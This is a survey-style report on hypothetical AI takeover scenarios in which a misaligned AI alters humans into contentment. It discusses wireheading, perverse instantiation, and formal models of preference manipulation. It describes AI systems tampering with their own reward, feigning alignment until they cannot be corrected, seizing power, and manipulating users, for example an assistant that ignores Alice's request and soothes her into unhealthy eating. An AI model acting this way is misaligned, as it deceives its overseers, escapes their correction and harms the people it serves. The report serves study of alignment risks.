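# Human survivors altered into contentment by a misaligned AI

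## What it would mean to be altered into contentment

Most accounts of catastrophe from advanced AI end with humanity extinct, or alive but with no say over its future. In a smaller group of scenarios, people survive and are satisfied. An AI system that has taken power over the world keeps humans alive but changes their brains, drives or values to fit its own poor idea of human welfare. They might live in drug-like bliss, become as placid as livestock, or permanently approve of the AI and everything it does. The term "engineered contentment" can cover all of these cases, in which satisfaction comes from altering people rather than improving their situation.

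No AI system has altered people into contentment. The scenarios come from philosophers and AI safety researchers, who ask what a very capable system would do if its goals were slightly different from the ones people meant to give it. Their evidence is indirect and comes from the behaviour of trained agents and chatbots, and from medical cases in which doctors changed a patient's mood by acting on the brain.

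### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers, or humanity, would want. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, uses the word in much the same way. A mild everyday example is an estate agent whose commission depends on a quick sale, which gives her slightly different goals from the owner who hired her. The more skilled she is, the worse this is for the owner, because she is better at talking the owner into a low offer. An AI's "goals", or what it "wants", means here what it reliably acts to bring about, and the scenarios don't depend on whether it has feelings.

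Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an informal essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that the AIs must have seized this power, rather than bought it from humans in deals they then largely honour, and that no human group may control them. A dictator who used an obedient AI to pacify his subjects would therefore fall outside the definition. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls that kind of danger an "AGI misuse catastrophe", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

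An AI takeover would put people in the position of an elderly person whose legal guardian controls their money, home and medical treatment in a country with no court to hear a complaint. Every scenario of engineered contentment assumes a similar loss of control, because people who could still refuse the treatment or switch the AI off could stop it as soon as the first patients seemed wrong to them.

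### Proxies and near misses

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Schools want educated children, but education is hard to measure, so they measure exam results, and teachers then teach to the test. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses this example in *Defining AI wireheading* and points out that it is mild, because teachers would drill pupils and make them memorise facts anyway. The proxy stays close to the goal because teachers have few ways to raise marks without also teaching something. A much more capable optimiser would have more such ways, so the gap between proxy and goal could widen.

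The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the bad version of this perverse instantiation, in which a system meets the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In Armstrong's example, people hoping for pleasanter weather ask a weather-controlling AI to raise air pressure, and it does so by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

Near-miss preferences are a different problem, though a bad proxy can cause them. These are AI goals that resemble concern for human welfare but get some necessary part of it wrong. On his website Reducing Suffering, the essayist Brian Tomasik gives the example of "mercy releases", a Buddhist custom of buying captive animals in order to free them. Organisations now order birds in bulk, and hunters wait near the release site to catch them again and resell them. If the buyers had cared nothing for animals, nobody would have trapped those birds. Tomasik worries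 that a near miss could fill the future with suffering, for instance if an AI set out to create happy minds and built them slightly wrong. The same reasoning applies when the minds come out cheerful. An AI that cared only about paperclips might kill people, but it would have no reason of its own to edit their feelings, because wanting people to be different requires some interest in them.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes how an AI could have almost every human value and still go badly wrong. The page is on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In their extreme case, engineers load every human value except the liking for novelty, and the AI steers towards a future in which the same best day repeats for ever. They do not expect this to happen, since engineers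 that good would probably catch the error. Their second example is closer to engineered contentment. An AI with a drive somewhat like conservationism might preserve humanity in a version it had edited to suit itself, much as a nature lover with enough power might edit the child-killing mosquito out of nature. The nature lover does care about nature, but she also has other preferences, and acting on all of them at once means removing the mosquito.

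Such editing is value modification when it changes what people want or approve of without their informed consent. It is hard to say what an AI ought to do instead, because "satisfy people's preferences" can mean several things. Soares coined the word pseudokindness for an agent's willingness to spend some of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weaker agents. The "pseudo" signals that satisfying preferences as they stand may not be kind. A more demanding standard is extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If a patient refuses an operation because he misread the leaflet, his extrapolated volition may still be to have it.

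### Wireheading an AI and wireheading a person

Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure directly in a brain or machine, bypassing the things that normally cause it. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate electrodes in their own brains. AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to AI safety, compares wireheading to reaching into an agent's head and turning up a counter that registers how satisfied it is.

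AI researchers mostly use "wireheading" for a machine that tampers with its own reward, rather than for a person altered into contentment. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, the system receives a number called the reward and learns to act in ways that increase it. A program calculates the reward from information about the state of the world. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a capable agent may have an incentive to tamper with this program or its output, much as humans take hedonic drugs. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives a deeper reason to expect tampering. Suppose people send a large reward when something in the world pleases them, and the agent has to work out what it was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them, and no observation can prove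 it wrong.

Small versions of this already occur in experiments. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents an internal signal of satisfied needs that they could top up themselves. The total reward from the signal was provably capped, and solving the task was the better policy at every setting tested. In both tasks tried, the agents nonetheless finished with their needs relieved and the task undone. They did better with no such signal, and they returned to the task when topping up carried a modest penalty. Two tasks are not many, but the result shows that agents can pursue self-administered satisfaction over a task with a higher reward, even when the satisfaction is limited. Language models may also be vulnerable. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that developers increasingly train models on the models' own assessments of their work, which gives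 the models potential control over their reward.

Wireheading humans should be treated separately from an AI wireheading itself, because the AI manipulates people's reward signals rather than its own. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI that is told to "make humans happy" and pumps everyone full of heroin. For clarity, this report uses "wireheading" alone for the human case and says that an AI "wireheads itself" when it manipulates its own reward signal.

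An AI that alters people into contentment can be wireheading. By Armstrong's definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that people use to measure the goal, so that the channel stops measuring it. His weather AI would be wireheading if it built a small dome around every barometer and pumped in air. If the goal is good human lives, and it is measured by how satisfied people say they are, then changing people so that they always report satisfaction is like building the dome. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) makes this connection explicit, saying that an AI whose reward comes from human feedback may have an incentive to "hack" the human.

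An AI whose only goal is human pleasure does not tamper with a measurement when it drugs people, because their pleasure is what it aims at. The people who set that goal made the mistake. Armstrong makes this point by saying that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder", and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) traces both perverse instantiation and self-wireheading to the difficulty of turning human values into a specification that a machine can pursue.

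### What changes, in whom, and why

Scenarios of engineered contentment differ along three lines, and an argument that works for one variety can fail badly for another.

Such alterations could differ in what the AI changes. It could change felt pleasure alone, as a drug does. It could change drives such as hunger, fear, restlessness, and the urge to compete or wander off. Or it could change values and judgement, meaning what a person would stand by after thinking it over. Changing one of these need not change the others. A man on a permanent heroin drip may feel wonderful and still believe, in a clear moment, that this is no way to live. A woman without restlessness might keep all her old opinions and never get round to acting on them. But if the AI has altered a survivor's judgement, she will sincerely say she is glad, because she no longer has the judgement that would have led her to object.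 Her testimony is then almost no evidence that the change was good for her.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short guide for AI researchers, gives human examples that help mark the limits of engineered contentment. Drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals in the brain, act on the signal directly, while meditation, according to the guide, changes what a person finds rewarding. Virtual reality instead feeds the brain false evidence that things are going well. Someone an AI deceived with a perfect simulation would still have her own values, and would be furious if she found out, so such deception is related to engineered contentment but is not a case of it.

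Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that have shrunk or shifted to fit bad circumstances, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. An AI might limit people's options and wait for their desires to adjust, with much the same effect as altering them directly. It is not obvious that this slower method is any better.

Scenarios also differ in whom the AI changes. It might alter people now living, or leave them alone and shape their descendants. *Are we the Wolves now?* describes an AI that encourages matches between people with traits it prefers, introduces genetic changes in the name of preventing disease, and eventually controls all breeding. Wolves became dogs in roughly this way, without any individual wolf turning into a dog. It is much harder to name a victim in this case, because the minds of the living are unchanged and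 their descendants never had different ones. The AI might also manufacture human-like creatures that are content from the start and have no tie to anyone who came before, which would replace people rather than alter them.

Cases also differ in why the AI makes people content. It might want people to be content for its own sake, perhaps because training left it with some proxy for human happiness or approval. Or it might keep people for another reason, such as a faint wish not to kill them or payment from another party that wants them alive, and find contented people less trouble, as a farmer does with docile cattle. The AI's motive probably affects how far the changes go. An AI that values the contented state itself has reason to maximize it and guard it forever. An AI that only wants people to be easier to keep has reason to stop once they are docile enough, which could leave much of the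 person intact. It also has less reason to go on keeping them if its original purpose lapses.

### How this differs from extinction and from disempowerment

Disempowerment alone is a disaster on most accounts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, treats the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, loosely an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. This could happen without anyone dying. But disempowered people can still be themselves. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes humans who live on with a small share of the universe's resources while a superintelligence runs the rest. It compares their position to living under the laws of physics, which govern every movement of a human body without coercing anyone's will. Such people could be bored,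 resentful or happy, and the feeling would be their own. People altered into contentment have lost control of their own reactions to disempowerment as well as control of the world.

Distinguishing this outcome from extinction is harder, because it depends on what counts as dying. Redwood Research counts a person as dead if they are modified without informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as death, or that turns them into an extremely different person. Its example is an AI that "rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it", though it considers such outcomes unlikely. The same essay defines extinction as every human dying, in this broad sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. An AI that rewired all of humanity in this way would therefore have caused extinction, even if all eight billion people were still biologically alive.

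The two questions are how an AI with near-miss preferences could come to treat people this way, and whether the people it had altered would be surviving humans. Facts about training and motivation bear on the first. The second could stay open even if we had a complete description of the AI and of every altered brain, since Redwood Research and someone who counts every living body as a survivor might agree on all those facts and still disagree about who survived.

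## An AI told to make people smile or be happy

An early proposal for making very intelligent machines safe was to have them value human happiness. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, did not trust rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to restrain such machines, because laws are always ambiguous and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed giving the machines an emotion instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into far more intelligent ones, as the values that reinforced or discouraged all their behaviour. Hibbard called the result love and modelled it on a mother's love for her children.

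He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that only tried to raise average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He also expected people to move their own minds into machines one day, and wanted them to accept in return that their selfish emotions would gradually be unlearned. He saw this as a voluntary bargain. The column does not discuss the possibility that a machine might alter people without asking, to make them easier to please.

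### Yudkowsky's objection and Hibbard's replies

Yudkowsky raised something close to that possibility on a mailing list in 2003. He wrote that a machine that valued happy faces and voices would be satisfied by "euphoride", an imaginary drug, and also by quintillions of tiny mannequins. It would seem to work until it could replace people. Only the drug is a case of engineered contentment, since the mannequins would leave nobody to be content.

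Hibbard (2003) answered that intelligence means using a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of one's behaviour. An intelligent machine, he argued, would connect happiness with family life, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with drug addiction. A baby loves its mother for warmth and milk, and those simple values later grow into richer ones. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

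The weak point in this reply is the comparison to a baby. A baby's simple likings grow into love because it has a human brain and grows up among other humans. Hibbard gave no reason why a machine starting with the same likings would develop them in the same direction.

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter asking whether Hibbard's AI would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

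Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that an AI is its code, whereas Hibbard was imagining an AI that receives its code, looks it over and hands it back if the code does the wrong thing. He argued that a young, weak AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, people's frowns come too late to correct it, because the smileys vastly outnumber them.

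Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) illustrates the point with an old story whose source he had never found. In the story, researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly sorted all the photographs they had not used in training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers' pictures of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and their pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Many different rules fit any set of examples, and they can disagree about cases that the examples don't include. An AI could easily see that a molecular smiley differs from a human smile and still count it as a smile, depending on where it had drawn the boundary of the concept.

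He added that a perfect concept of a smile would not help. An AI that counted exactly the right faces as smiling would still "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different error. By 2008 he had restated the machine's goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he now accepted that an AI with this goal would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He did not concede the smiley-face argument, which he called "moot". The problem he did concede damages the proposal more, because it does not depend on any mistake in recognition. Even an AI that measured life satisfaction perfectly would have the same reason to change people.

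### Bostrom's smiles and electrodes

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used smiles and happiness to illustrate perverse instantiation. In his sequence of examples, programmers try to repair each goal after seeing how it fails. The philosopher John Danaher discussed these examples in a commentary for IEET, a technology ethics institute.

Bostrom imagines programmers who give an AI the goal "make us smile". They expect it to tell jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile. They try again with "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles", and the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. They then ask for what they wanted all along, "make us happy", and the AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, similar to devices doctors have used to change patients' moods. Bostrom also considers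 an AI that turns people into digital minds, drugs them, and replays a recording of one blissful episode forever.

The second goal fails because it rules out only one method of reaching the same outcome, so the AI can find another. The third goal is an improvement because it concerns a feeling rather than a facial expression. But an electrode would still produce that feeling more easily and reliably than a good life would, and either one would satisfy the goal.

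Loosemore collected several similar scenarios in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* in order to argue against them. In one, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, an AI that maximises pleasure puts everybody on a dopamine drip. In another, by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI rewires people so that they are happiest "when sitting quietly in jars".

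*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, describes these as "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction. The label fits people living with electrodes in their heads only under Redwood Research's broad definition of death. The guide also notes that malignant failures require a great deal of success, because only an extremely competent AI could operate on everyone's brain.

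### Why understanding the makers would not help

Bostrom agrees that an AI this clever might know what the programmers meant. "However, its final goal is to make us happy", he writes, and this is a different goal from doing what they meant.

Sexual desire exists because it led our ancestors to have children, but people who learn this do not throw away their contraceptives. They understand why the desire evolved, but they still want the same things. In the same way, an AI could write an accurate essay on what its makers intended and then use the electrodes anyway. Hibbard's point about the smileys therefore supports less than he thought. Even a superintelligence that never confuses smiles with happiness will pursue smiles and ignore happiness if its training has made it want smiles.

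An AI that understands its programmers' intentions could be even more dangerous. Bostrom argues that the AI has a practical reason to find out what they meant, so that it can pretend to care about it until they can no longer stop it. Danaher complains that this possibility has "significant epistemic costs". If a dangerous AI would behave well during testing, then good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety, and it is hard to say what evidence could reassure anyone.

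Loosemore thinks these scenarios are incoherent. If a person suggested forcibly rewiring everyone on Earth to be happy in bottles, most people would think that person insane, so he asks why a machine that suggested the same thing should count as superintelligent. He thinks the scenarios depend on an old-fashioned design in which an AI reasons by strict logic from written goals and treats its conclusions as certain. He suggests that engineers could add code that checks with the programmers whenever a plan seems to conflict with their intentions. Or they could build the AI more like a brain, so that many weak considerations together settle each decision and no single line of code can make it go badly wrong.

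Loosemore is right that engineers don't have to build a machine that never doubts itself. His brain-like design could also make bizarre plans less likely, because the AI would weigh many considerations, including ordinary human objections. But sound reasoning does not guarantee good goals. A poisoner may weigh evidence carefully, admit mistakes and revise his plan when it goes wrong. Loosemore asks why the AI would rewire its programmers before asking their permission. It might do so if it cared only about hearing "yes" and not about whether they really agreed, since rewiring them would also produce that answer. The AI would therefore have to want to pass the check with its programmers honestly, which is harder to arrange than getting it to pass.

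### The goods that a goal leaves out

The smiley-face and electrode examples are stories, and a reader may suspect they were contrived. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same problem mathematically and works out when it must end badly.

In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the world cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Each feature also has a minimum level. The person can change the world only through a robot, whose goal counts some of the features but leaves out at least one. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on that goal until it reaches the highest possible score, or for ever if there is none.

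The first proof shows that if the process settles, every feature the goal leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the goal counts, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. This happens even if the robot has no hostility towards the things it destroys.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor might be quite comfortable. According to the paper's main theorem, the robot will eventually push the person below a given level of welfare, however miserable, if two conditions hold. The first is that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that at least one uncounted feature has a low enough floor. When the first condition fails, the robot could pursue some incomplete goal to the limit without ruining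 the person.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. Total welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two features the designers choose. The early rise makes the problem harder to catch in time, because the system looks like a success while it still has easy improvements to make.

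A smaller example shows what the size of the loss depends on. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among four goods: pleasant feeling, friendship, knowledge and freedom. Its goal counts only pleasant feeling, so it spends all 100 units there. Someone who counted all four could give each 25 units. The table compares these choices under three rules for combining the goods into welfare, and adds an AI whose goal includes three of the four.

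| Rule for welfare | All four goods counted | Three goods counted | Only pleasant feeling counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 20 | 17.3 | 10 |
| Product | 390,625 | 0 | 0 |

Numbers can be compared only within a row. Under the plain sum, a unit of pleasure fully makes up for a lost unit of friendship, and the AI's narrow goal does no damage.

Under the sum of square roots, each additional unit of a good adds less welfare than the one before it. The even split gives 4 × √25 = 20 and the AI's choice gives √100 = 10, so half the welfare is lost. An even split of only 25 units would also have produced 4 × √6.25 = 10, so the AI's choice wastes three quarters of the resources.

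If the four goods are multiplied together, no amount of one can make up for the complete absence of another. The even split gives 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625, while the AI's choice gives 100 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0. A goal that includes only three of the four goods also gives 0 if the AI leaves the fourth at zero.

The three rules also show where the theorem applies. The plain sum fails its first condition because, without floors, the AI could trade one good for another forever without changing the total. Under square roots, a floor of zero keeps the total from falling below 10. The product satisfies both conditions, which is easier to see by taking its logarithm. This is the sum of the logarithms of the goods, and each of those falls without limit as the good shrinks towards zero.

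The harm done by a narrow goal depends on whether the goods it includes can replace the ones it omits. The theorem does not show whether the goods in human lives can be replaced this way. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only thing worth having would say the AI's goal left nothing out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. The robot could keep everything its goal leaves out unchanged, so that a higher score would mean higher welfare. Or the person could keep revising the goal to cover the features that matter most to her at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and does not stop her from revising the goal. A takeover removes the last condition. Altering people into contentment would also keep them from revising the goal, since people who are satisfied with everything see no reason to change it.

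The model also assumes a goal for which more is always better, so the theorem doesn't cover goals with an upper limit, such as making people reasonably happy. Bostrom doubts that limits would help much. In his example, an AI that has to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it keeps making more in case it has miscounted. An AI with a modest happiness target might similarly add a second electrode in case the first one failed.

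### Whether one missing value is enough

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile as well as complicated. By fragile he meant that losing just one of certain values would leave the future worth almost nothing. One of his examples is a mind that lacks only boredom, an early version of the best day that repeats forever in his later book. Another has every human value except an appreciation of conscious experience. It is not conscious, so nobody enjoys the real discoveries it makes. He wasn't sure this second mind was possible, and he did not claim that every value was this important. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as his top three.

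In a passage that Danaher quotes, Yudkowsky later compared the problem to dialling a phone number. Getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. The comparison assumes that values combine like the product in the table. Under the square-root rule, an AI with three goods out of four keeps about 87 per cent of the welfare. Yudkowsky's argument requires only a few values to behave like factors in a product, and his examples support treating boredom and consciousness this way. For people who might be altered into contentment, another candidate is the value we place on consent. An AI could care about pleasure, health and company, and lack only the reluctance to operate on people who have said no.

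Small errors in a reward can also have large effects on behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple example. An agent earns a large reward for reaching a final goal, and then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If its designers mistakenly give a twentieth of that reward for a step on the way to the goal, but get everything else right, the agent earns the most reward by staying at that step for ever. For instance, if the final reward is 100 and it takes 1,000 unrewarded moments to get another chance at it, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per moment, while staying at the step earns 5. The result concerns one constructed example and does not show that most errors behave this way.

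Loosemore objects that doomsday scenarios describe AI as if one parameter slightly over a threshold would irrevocably commit it to "stuffing humans into dopamine jars". Engineers routinely build sanity checks into real systems. His objection is strongest when many considerations guide the AI at once, because an error in one then has less influence. It is weaker if the AI lacks the value that would have triggered the check.

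Another criticism is that boredom may not be so fragile or so particular to humans. Any creature that must keep learning in a changing world has a reason to leave what it knows and try something new. Fruit flies looking for food and coast guards looking for survivors both use a search pattern that mixes many short moves with occasional long ones, because it is mathematically efficient. If so, competing AIs would also need something like boredom, and a future of endless repetition is less likely.

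But this defence depends on continued competition. An AI that has taken over has no rivals, and once it has found the most pleasant state a human brain can be in, it may have nothing left to look for. It might also keep its own curiosity, which it needs to run the world, but see no use for human curiosity.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

Hibbard and Bostrom both imagined designers who choose a goal and install it. Developers of large language models in 2025 and 2026 instead train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, then reward it for responses that score well with human raters, other models or automatic checks. The reward strengthens whatever tendencies produced the response, and those may or may not form a single goal. Nobody writes "make us happy" into the model, and the reward is not an instruction that it follows.

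Present models have absorbed much of what people have written about happiness, including many arguments about electrodes and permanent smiles, and can explain at length why a paralysed smile isn't happiness. A literal-minded genie that misunderstands its instructions is therefore a poor picture of them. This changes the problem that concerned Yudkowsky in 2008, when he thought the hard part was communicating the boundaries of a concept like "good".

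Commentators disagree about whether current models' grasp of happiness refutes Bostrom. He assumed that an AI would understand us and claimed that it could still want something else, so the models' understanding does not contradict him. It does count against a scenario in which an AI acquires a rich concept of happiness only when it is already too powerful to correct, because developers can still retrain the models that now have the concept. Whether developers can make that concept, rather than a similar one, guide what a model does is still an open question.

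Yudkowsky's point about timing still holds despite the change in method. Training rewards or discourages only what an AI does during training. Chatbots can please people by talking to them but cannot rewire their brains, so no model has received a lower score for doing that. Models have been trained on text saying it would be wrong, and developers may have rewarded them for agreeing. Nobody has yet seen what a model would do if it could rewire people's brains.

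## An AI that changes what people want so that it can satisfy them

A designer who worries that any goal she writes down will leave something out could instead have the AI find out what each person wants. One method for this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI watches what a person does, works out which reward function, or rule for scoring outcomes, would explain the behaviour, and adopts it as its own. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes the method's early successes, including a radio-controlled helicopter that learned stunts from human pilots. He also points out that an AI that learned a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him gamble.

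Stuart Armstrong's *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* describes an AI that creates a habit in a person and then satisfies it.

### An injection nobody asked for

In Armstrong's example, the AI can either force heroin on a person or leave the person alone. Someone forcibly injected desperately seeks more, while someone left alone mildly avoids the drug. The AI doesn't know this at first. Its designers have given it a rough idea that people think heroin is bad, so it puts a 45 per cent probability on a strong dislike of the drug and 45 per cent on a mild one.

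If the dislike is strong, injecting scores −2 and leaving the person alone scores 2. If it is mild, the scores are −1 and 1. Even if the remaining 10 per cent of the probability all went to a strong liking for heroin, the case most favourable to injecting, the expected score for injecting would be 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15. The expected score for leaving the person alone would be 1.15, so the AI leaves them alone.

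Then the AI learns how people behave, including how they react to heroin. It assumes that people act rationally on preferences that never change. The only preference that fits both this assumption and this behavior is to want heroin strongly if forced to take it, and to want mildly to avoid it otherwise. Injecting the person leads to a strong wish that the AI can satisfy, which scores 2, while leaving them alone satisfies only a mild wish, which scores 1, so the AI injects them.

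The AI now predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, but it makes a wrong assumption about what that behaviour reveals. A better assumption would be that heroin overwrites preferences, so craving after a forced dose is no evidence of what the person wanted before. Both assumptions predict the same behaviour, so the AI cannot discover which is right by watching people. It behaved well until it became well informed. It doesn't regard itself as manipulating anybody, because it treats the preference as a fixed fact it has discovered.

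One reader of Armstrong's post replied that it is reasonable to avoid heroin unless you are already addicted. Another imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms, which would be pointless to start but sensible to continue. Both replies are fair. The person's behaviour shows how strongly he avoids the drug before he is addicted and how strongly he wants it afterwards, but not whether he would rather be addicted. The AI's mistake is to fill this gap by assuming that satisfying a strong desire is better than satisfying a mild one, so it favours the injection.

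### Why a goal of satisfying people rewards changing them

An AI that aims to satisfy preferences has the same problem that Hibbard conceded for life satisfaction, because it can narrow the gap between what people want and what they get by changing either. Suppose a man wants to sail round the world. The AI can build him a boat and teach him to sail it, or it can make him want a bath as much as he used to want the voyage. If the AI's goal counts whatever he wants at the time, both plans achieve it, and the second is easier.

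Another of Armstrong's readers took this idea to an extreme and suggested replacing the human with something easier to satisfy, "like a rock". Christian finds similar reasoning in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, where people live inside a Machine that meets all their needs. Their society kills unusually strong infants because it believes an athlete could never be happy in such a life.

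The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the argument to existing technology in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible* recounts his discussion of the algorithms that choose what social media users see, which developers typically design to maximise some measure of engagement, such as clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by finding items that suit the user. It can also make the user more predictable, which lets it show him items he is more likely to click on. It can do this without any concept of a preference, simply by repeating whatever has led to more clicks.

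According to the summary, these algorithms have pushed users towards more extreme political views. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This suggests that the platform had influenced them, but it doesn't establish that an algorithm had learned to change users because changed users click more, as Russell's argument requires.

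*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a small-scale case of engineered contentment, produced by conversation alone. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. It therefore ignores her original request and supports her routine unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

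### Preferences as something the AI can act on

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework to describe exactly what goes wrong in such cases. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a single reward function that scores what happens. The agent looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward.

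Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything in the person that affects how he judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the world is in state s, the person is in cognitive state θ and the AI takes action a, a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each combination of new world state s′ and new cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change both the world and the person. Each θ also has its own reward function, so a person can give the same event a high score on Monday and a low one on Friday if his cognitive state has changed.

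By one definition, an AI influences a person if the likely course of their cognitive states differs from what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. A goal creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that goal influences the person. The baseline is hard to identify in practice. For example, it isn't clear what doing nothing means for a service whose only function is to recommend things.

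Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The designer must then decide which of those reward functions should count. They argue that she can't avoid this decision by treating θ as one more fact about the world and using a single reward function that takes it into account. If that function scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, she has already made a choice, and not an obviously good one. Otherwise, she still has to decide how the different preferences should count.

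### Ten days under eight standards

A small example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose an AI can either leave a man alone for ten days or keep him on a drug. By his present preferences, an ordinary day scores 5 and a drugged day scores −10. If the AI drugs him on the first day, he wakes on the second with new preferences, by which a drugged day scores 100 and an ordinary one 0. He keeps these preferences as long as the AI keeps supplying the drug, and if the AI never drugs him, he keeps his old ones. The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Carroll and colleagues' example of an AI that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

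They compare eight standards that an AI could follow. The table applies each of them to the ten days.

| Standard | Preferences that count | Total if drugged | Total if left alone | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has each day | 890 | 50 | Injects |
| Final | Those he has at the end | 1,000 | 50 | Injects |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | −100 | 50 | Leaves him alone |
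| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the AI | −100 | 50 | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has each day, but the AI may not alter their course | Breaks the rule | 50 | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Those he has today, counting today only | −10 (first day) | 5 (first day) | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | One set that the designers pick | −100 by the old set, 1,000 by the new | 50 by the old set, 0 by the new | Depends on the set |
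| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have, each with a veto | −100 by the old set, 1,000 by the new | 50 by the old set, 0 by the new | Leaves him alone |

Under the real-time standard, the man's first day scores −10 and each of the other nine scores 100, so the total is −10 + 9 × 100 = 890. Under the final standard, the altered man judges all ten days. He now approves of the injection he hated at the time, so the first day also scores 100 and the total is 10 × 100 = 1,000.

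ParetoUD (the UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may follow a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. If several policies pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing policy scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. This rules out the drug in the man's case, because it scores lower than inaction under his old preferences.

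The two standards that lead to the injection resemble ones already used to train AI systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly follow something like the real-time standard, since a click records what the user wants at that moment. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final standard, because raters judge a response after it has affected them.

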